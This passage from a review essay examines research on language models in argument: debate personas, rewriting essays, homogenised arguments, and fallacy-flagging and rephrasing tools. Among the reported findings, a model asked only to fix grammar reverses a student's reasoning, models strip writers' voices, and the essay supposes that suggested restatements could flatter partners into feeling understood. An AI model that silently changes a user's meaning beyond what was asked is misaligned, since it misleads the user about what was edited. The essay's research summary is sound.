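| Average of models | 67%, 76% | 18%, 7% | 15%, 17% |

Gajewska and colleagues conclude that most models rigidly prefer logical defences and fail to use counterattacks as people do, but the figures support a milder conclusion. Most human answers were also rebuttals, and Gemini 3.0 Pro as a generic debater rebutted slightly less often than people did. With only 97 human answers, the human counterattack rate of 32% could easily be off by nine points in either direction by chance. The rates for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1 fall within that range, while GPT 4.1 mini is the clear outlier.

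The labels are also uncertain. One human expert, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1 classified the answers, and disagreements were settled by majority vote and human oversight. The expert's agreement with each model was fairly good (kappa of 0.62 and 0.63), but both models were among the five being tested.

Adding a persona did not bring the models closer to human behaviour overall, although it is supposed to have done so. The total gap between the model average and people across undercutters, counterattacks and rebuttals was 34 points both with and without personas. Personas brought undercutters close to the human rate and raised counterattacks by two points, but they also moved rebuttals further from the human rate, from 67% to 76%.

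Using politicians as the standard is a bigger problem, because a model could become more like them by attacking opponents more often, without arguing any better. In one printed exchange, a candidate accused of embarrassing women on television and Twitter replies by attacking Bill and Hillary Clinton's treatment of women. GPT 5.1, playing the same candidate, also attacked the opponent's side. A voter couldn't learn from either answer whether the accusation is true.

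Aikin recommends avoiding attacks when other evidence is available, because people tend to find them relevant when aimed at their opponents and irrelevant when aimed at their own side. This makes a model's general lean towards substance a sensible default, provided that it can recognise exceptions like Carl.

The researchers blame the shortage of counterattacks on safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output. They didn't test this, for example by comparing versions of one model before and after that training. The explanation is plausible for GPT 4.1 mini, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which presumably also had safety training, counterattacked in about a quarter of cases. When models did counterattack, they were often openly abusive, which one wouldn't expect if training had simply suppressed attacks. Gajewska and colleagues think the models confuse legitimate criticism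 of character with abuse.

Even if the explanation is right, the study measured replies to attacks, where a high rebuttal rate isn't evidence of redirection. Citing Clinton's travel record directly answers a question about her stamina. Ignoring the accusation and turning to her health policy would be redirection, but none of the study's three reply types was designed to capture that. Undercutters come closest, because using one means questioning whether the accusation matters. Models acting as generic debaters used undercutters twice as often as people did, but the difference disappeared once the models had a persona.

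One printed answer does turn to the substance. In 1984 Ronald Reagan joked that he wouldn't exploit his opponent's youth and inexperience. Grok 4.1, playing the opponent, said the election was about "judgment, leadership, and results" and criticised Reagan's record on Lebanon and arms control. Turning to the substance seems right here, because the joke made no serious accusation to answer.

### Edits that take the speaker out

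The closest evidence on rewriting comes from a study of essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The students had revised their own drafts after expert feedback. The models received the same drafts and feedback, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

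Some edits changed what the writer was arguing. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The paper gives examples of such changes but doesn't count them. The expert's feedback could also include requests to change the content, which would partly conflict with an instruction to fix only the grammar.

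A more general change is relevant to Ana's complaint. When asked for general revisions, the models cut the share of pronouns by 40% to 60%, and even when asked for minimal edits, they cut it by 31% to 56%. The students' own revisions changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5%. The models also removed anecdotes and informal phrases.

The complaint "You told the council that I want to ban cars" needs "you" and "I" to show who misquoted whom. A smoother version, such as "There seems to be some confusion about the scope of the proposal", omits this, and Ben could agree with it without correcting anything. This example is only a guess at what would happen, because Abdulhai and colleagues edited essays on a public question, which contain few complaints of this kind.

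The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who had the model write much of the text took a neutral position 68.9% more often than people without access. They also felt the essay was less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with it. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so people with weak opinions may have relied on it more.

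### A drift towards safe general points

A reply can stay on the substance of a dispute and still leave out its particulars. Suppose Ben's real worry is that he drives down the school street to get to a hospital shift that starts at nine. A model might turn this into "Road closures can place a disproportionate burden on commuters." That sentence is about the policy, and few people would object to it, but it gives Ana much less to answer than the details of Ben's commute would.

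Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured a tendency of this kind in *Argument Collapse*. They used 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. In each debate or forum, several people had answered the same question. Five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

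Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument and supporting reasons from every essay and judged which ones substantially overlapped. An argument is unique if nobody else in the same group and debate made it. Because larger groups offer more chances of a match, the researchers calculated how often an argument would be unique in a sample of fixed size. If one of nine writers shares an argument with exactly one other, a random sample of five that includes the first writer has a one-half chance of leaving out the second, so the argument counts as half unique.

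| Share of arguments that are unique | People | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting reasons, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

The figures for supporting reasons come from smaller sets of essays that already shared a main argument. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others wrote about cultural differences, religious purification or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

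The gap for main arguments probably overstates the difference between models and ordinary writers. Editors invited the human contributors, presumably in part because they would disagree. The comparison also used one representative argument per model, which hides any variety among that model's essays.

Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised the share of unique main arguments to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But each model still produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments matched nothing a person had written. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

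Another condition more closely resembles helping Ben. Each model received one human writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective. When the same model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, only 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves. Telling a model who Ben is and what he thinks may not be enough for it to give his reasons. He would have to mention the hospital shift himself, and then check that the model kept it. The experiment can't show how often a model would keep such a reason, because the models never received the writers' own reasons.

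Kim and colleagues describe the models' shared reasons as general and hedged, and people's as concrete. One person recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, whereas MiniMax wrote about cybersecurity failures creating "significant externalities". The contrast isn't always so clear, since one of their examples of an abstract solution is GPT's fairly definite proposal that crime laboratories should be independent of police and prosecutors. In debates with two clear sides, the models also took a strong position in only 63.4% of essays, compared with 76.1% for people.

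Training may encourage these habits. Developers often use automatic evaluators, some trained on human preferences, to decide which answers a model should produce more often. Kim and colleagues tried six evaluators on essays from the same debates, and all six tended to score essays with common arguments above essays with unusual ones. For human essays, the one with the common argument scored higher in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator. The study measured the variety of arguments and not their quality, so the common argument may sometimes have deserved the higher score. The researchers also didn't train a model with these evaluators to see whether its arguments became more alike.

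## Do fair restatements, and tools that offer them, help people argue?

Speakers who misrepresent an opponent lose some credibility with onlookers, but those who restate the opponent's position fairly seem to gain no more credibility than those who don't restate it at all. Neither misrepresentation nor fair restatement had a clear effect on persuasion. The best evidence on tools built on language models concerns one that suggested new phrasings during political chats. It made users' partners feel better understood, but the researchers didn't test whether users described their partners' views more accurately.

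"Help" could mean that Ben understands Ana's proposal better, writes to her more civilly, or wins over more of the council. He could do any one of these without the others. For example, he might reply politely but persuade nobody, or understand her proposal and still be rude about it.

### How onlookers judge a misrepresentation

Younis ran three experiments, each with 200 English speakers, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. Participants read six dialogues about where to donate money, for example to a charity that helps one identifiable person or to one that helps unidentified people. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity, and Speaker B replied with an argument for the other. B's argument was always the same, but B opened with an accurate restatement of A's case, a misrepresentation with the same number of words, or neither. In a pre-test, 81 other people rated the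 restatements 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy and the misrepresentations 2.54.

The table shows how participants' ratings of Speaker B differed, in points on seven-point scales. Only the four negative figures for trustworthiness and reasonableness are statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Misrepresentation minus fair restatement | Misrepresentation minus no restatement | Fair restatement minus no restatement |
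|---|---|---|---|
| B's trustworthiness | −0.39 | −0.35 | +0.04 |
| Reasonableness of B's reply | −0.74 | −0.67 | +0.07 |
| Agreement with B and B's persuasiveness | −0.15 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| Willingness to choose B's charity | 0.00 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Younis suggests that participants judged B's reasons, which never changed, separately from how B had treated A. That is plausible, but the design may also have hidden an effect. B then praised the other charity instead of directly attacking the view attributed to A, so the dialogues lacked the attack that completes a straw man and presumably gives it most of its persuasive force.

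This could also explain why fair restatement brought no benefit. Earlier research found that speakers gain credibility and persuade more people when they mention opposing arguments and refute them, but not when they only mention them. The participants were also onlookers, whereas Dennett and Rapoport expected fair restatement to work on the opponent, who would listen more willingly after seeing that the critic had understood. To test that, researchers would have to ask the person whose argument was restated, like Ana, rather than onlookers like the council.

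Straw men may work better on some audiences than on others. In a 2009 experiment by Bizer and colleagues, which Younis reviews, people chose between two fictitious candidates for public office. Using a straw man made no difference overall, but it helped a candidate when participants believed the post was in a distant state and had no effect when they believed it was in their own. Ben's straw man might therefore work better on people in another town than on parents at the school.

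The experiments measured only immediate reactions. A straw man could help Ben later if Ana spends her whole reply correcting it, or hurt him if the council trusts his next argument less.

### How readers' politics affects their judgment

Seremeta and colleagues studied 20 left-leaning people with a strong interest in politics. The experiment therefore shows how people judge their own side and the other side, but it can't show how left-wing and right-wing readers differ. Participants read 30 political exchanges, 20 of which ended in a straw man that changed the scope of the original claim. In one of these, a speaker says we should do more to help refugees, and another answers that we can't let "anyone and everyone" into the country.

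The researchers told participants to ignore their own views and rate only the quality of the reasons, from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings of the replies:

| Reply | Left-wing | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | 6.01 | 2.50 |
| No straw man | 7.09 | 3.12 |

Participants rated left-wing straw men almost twice as highly as right-wing replies that contained none. On average, right-wing replies scored 3.66 points lower than left-wing ones, and straw men scored 0.85 points lower than other replies. Some of the 0.85-point gap may have another cause, because the straw men and the other replies were different texts about different issues. Younis avoided this problem by keeping the rest of each dialogue the same.

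Politics had no clear effect on whether people noticed the straw man. When an interviewer asked participants why they had given each score, without mentioning fallacies, they pointed out fewer than half of the straw men on either side. With only 20 people, the study was too small to rule out a substantial difference between the two sides.

The interview resembles unprompted recognition more than detection, because nobody asked participants to look for a fallacy. In the staged conversations by Niu and colleagues, the four older models recognised 22% to 38% of straw men. We can't use these two tests to rank people against models, because the people were explaining scores for exchanges they had already read twice, while the models were playing a character in the conversation. But people also often fail to mention a straw man when nobody asks about one.

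### Flagging fallacies in online comments

A tool could in principle point out the straw men that readers miss. In *Iffy-Or-Not*, Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) tested ION, a browser extension that flags other fallacies in online comments. ION highlights suspect passages, suggests web searches about them and offers questions for the reader to consider. It uses Llama 3 8B, a small model, to identify five fallacies: ad hominem, questionable claims about causes, and appeals to authority, popularity and emotion.

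The researchers told users that ION was 84% accurate. They calculated this from examples in LOGIC, Jin and colleagues' collection of quiz questions, after dropping two fallacies that the model identified poorly. They also gave the model 99 statements of scientific fact and, judging from their counts, it wrongly flagged only about four. Plain facts are an easy test, so this result is weak evidence of how often ION would flag fair comments.

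Eighteen people then used ION on one Reddit discussion and worked on another without it. Their task was to choose two dubious passages and write notes that would help later readers judge them. With ION, they started more web searches (4.1 on average versus 2.9) and looked at more results (6.3 versus 4.4). They treated the highlights as general warnings, and few read the explanations of the fallacies. Their notes took much the same form with and without ION, and they were about equally satisfied with both.

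The flags seem to have encouraged people to check claims, but the study didn't measure whether those people understood the commenters better, wrote more politely or persuaded anyone.

### Teaching people to find the fault themselves

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, tried to teach people to recognise fallacies unaided. Their tutor, LFTutor, uses a language model to debate a learner who thinks a fallacious passage is sound. Their example passage is an argument that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals.

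LFTutor first checks whether the learner is repeating an earlier point. It then looks for what is missing from the learner's argument and chooses whether to explain the fault, ask for evidence, question an assumption or refute the argument. Here it might ask for examples of the friend's actions harming the candidate's own performance. Finally, it checks that the reply follows the chosen approach.

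In 1,000 debates with simulated learners, LFTutor held its position 88% of the time, whereas GPT-4o with a simple instruction to act as a teacher did so 9% of the time. Holding firm is good teaching if the passage is fallacious, but if a fair passage has been wrongly labelled as fallacious, the learner is right to object and the tutor should give way.

Shi and colleagues also had 20 people debate both tutors about passages the participants considered logically valid. The participants rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the simpler tutor 3.35. These ratings show which tutor people preferred, not whether they became better at recognising fallacies. A test of learning would ask people to judge new passages, some of them fair, before and after the lesson.

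### Suggesting new phrasings during a conversation

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a tool that worked on users' own messages. In October 2022, they recruited 1,574 people for online chats about US gun laws and paired each with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. On every other turn, it offered three alternatives to the message that person had written:

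- one that restated the partner's main point,
- one that acknowledged the partner's right to a different view,
- one that was simply more polite.

Users could send or edit any of these suggestions, or keep the original. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and 30% of the accepted ones were restatements.

Partners of users who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about four percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they "felt heard and understood". They also became 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to express and argue for their views, or about six points in chats long enough for four suggestions. The users didn't rate the conversation higher, but they too became more willing to respect opponents. Views on gun policy changed no more than in chats without the assistant. Nearly three months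 later, the researchers found no lasting effects.

This comes closer to testing Dennett's advice than the charity experiments do, because people reacted to restatements of their own views. But the results combine all three kinds of suggestion, so the restatements may have contributed little.

People can also feel understood when they have been misunderstood. Argyle and colleagues checked that the suggestions kept to the topics of the original messages, such as background checks, but a straw man of someone's view on background checks would also keep to the topic. Partners would probably have noticed a bad distortion, but they might not have objected to a flattering one.

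### Later experiments on tone and persuasion

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) studied how the style of a counterargument affects the reply. They asked 3,303 people in the US and UK to state a political position, then showed them a counterargument written by a language model. According to The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm*, the model was GPT-4 and the experiment ran in July and August 2023.

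A reply counted as high quality if it was respectful, free of partisan attacks, and either gave a clear reason or showed willingness to compromise. A respectful counterargument raised the share of high-quality replies by nine percentage points compared with a disrespectful one. A counterargument that used evidence instead of emotion raised it by six points, and one that showed willingness to compromise raised it by five. The researchers estimate that combining all three and leaving out any party label would raise the share from 24% to 47%. Participants also became more open to other viewpoints when the counterargument was respectful or used evidence, but their political attitudes didn't change.

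Hruschka and Appel (2026) did find a change in attitudes. They had 1,035 US adults chat with one of three bots. One argued firmly against their views, another did so in a more accepting way, and the third discussed an unrelated topic. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views. This may not conflict with the other results, because Argyle and colleagues and Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues compared different ways of arguing, rather than comparing an argument with an unrelated conversation. Counterarguments may change people's minds even if kinder versions don't change more minds.

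Several of these studies measured at least one of the outcomes that Ben might want. The ION and LFTutor studies measured none of them.

| Study | Understanding the opponent | Civil tone | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younis | Not measured | Not measured | No significant effect |
| Seremeta and colleagues | Memory of the original argument, with no clear effect of politics | Not measured | Not measured, only the perceived quality of arguments |
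| Argyle and colleagues | Partners felt better understood, but accuracy was not measured | Messages became more polite | No additional change in policy views |
| Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues | Not measured, though openness to other views rose | Respectful counterarguments drew more respectful replies | No change in attitudes |

The closest result on better understanding comes from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), in which a ten-minute conversation with an AI corrected Americans' misperceptions of the other party. That might help Ben if he has the wrong idea about campaigners in general, but he would still have to read Ana's message to learn what she proposed. The paper also reports that people were much less averse to talking with an AI from the other side than with a person. This fits Willis's philosophical argument in *Bridging the Divide* (2026) that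 models offer a low-risk place to rehearse arguments and explore opposing views.

Arguing the opponent's case with a chatbot may not make people feel warmer towards the other side. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who had to argue against their own view with an AI partner became no less polarised in their feelings than people who did a similar task without AI. The AI partner helped more when people defended their own view. These results are about feelings towards each side, so Ben might still understand Ana better after arguing her case.

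### Fallacy labels as weapons

Suppose Ben installs a tool that flags fallacies in other people's messages. It highlights a line in Ana's latest reply, and he answers "That's a straw man" without addressing what she said about commuters. The label may look impartial because it came from software, but he never runs the tool on his own draft. Such tools often raise false alarms, and if this is one, he has also accused her of something she didn't do. Even if the label is right, her proposal may still be good.

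The study of ION offers some evidence of this last mistake. Three of the 18 participants said they had dismissed claims as false because they contained a fallacy, although most said they hadn't. Lim and colleagues also report that participants became more cynical about the comments they read. One participant's note began "Hysterical statement", but the same person wrote "Oversimplistic comment" without the tool, so ION may not have caused the tone.

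The extra web searches count somewhat against the worry, since someone who only wanted a label to use against an opponent wouldn't need to check anything. But participants were annotating strangers' comments for a researcher, not trying to win an argument. Partisanship could make misuse more likely in a real dispute. If Ben judges arguments as the participants in Seremeta and colleagues' study did, he will probably accept a flag on Ana's message more readily than one on his own. Ana may also take the label as an insult, and Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found that disrespectful arguments drew more disrespectful replies.

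Using the tool on Ben's own draft would avoid much of this. Lim and colleagues suggest that a future version of ION could check users' messages before they post them. If it found a straw man in Ben's draft, it might ask, "Ana proposed closing one street for half an hour. Do you want to answer that?" Ben could ignore the question, as users in the gun-law chats turned down about a third of the suggestions. To test whether this helps, researchers could give some people a tool that checks their own drafts and others one that checks their opponents' messages, then ask the opponents how fairly the replies described their views.
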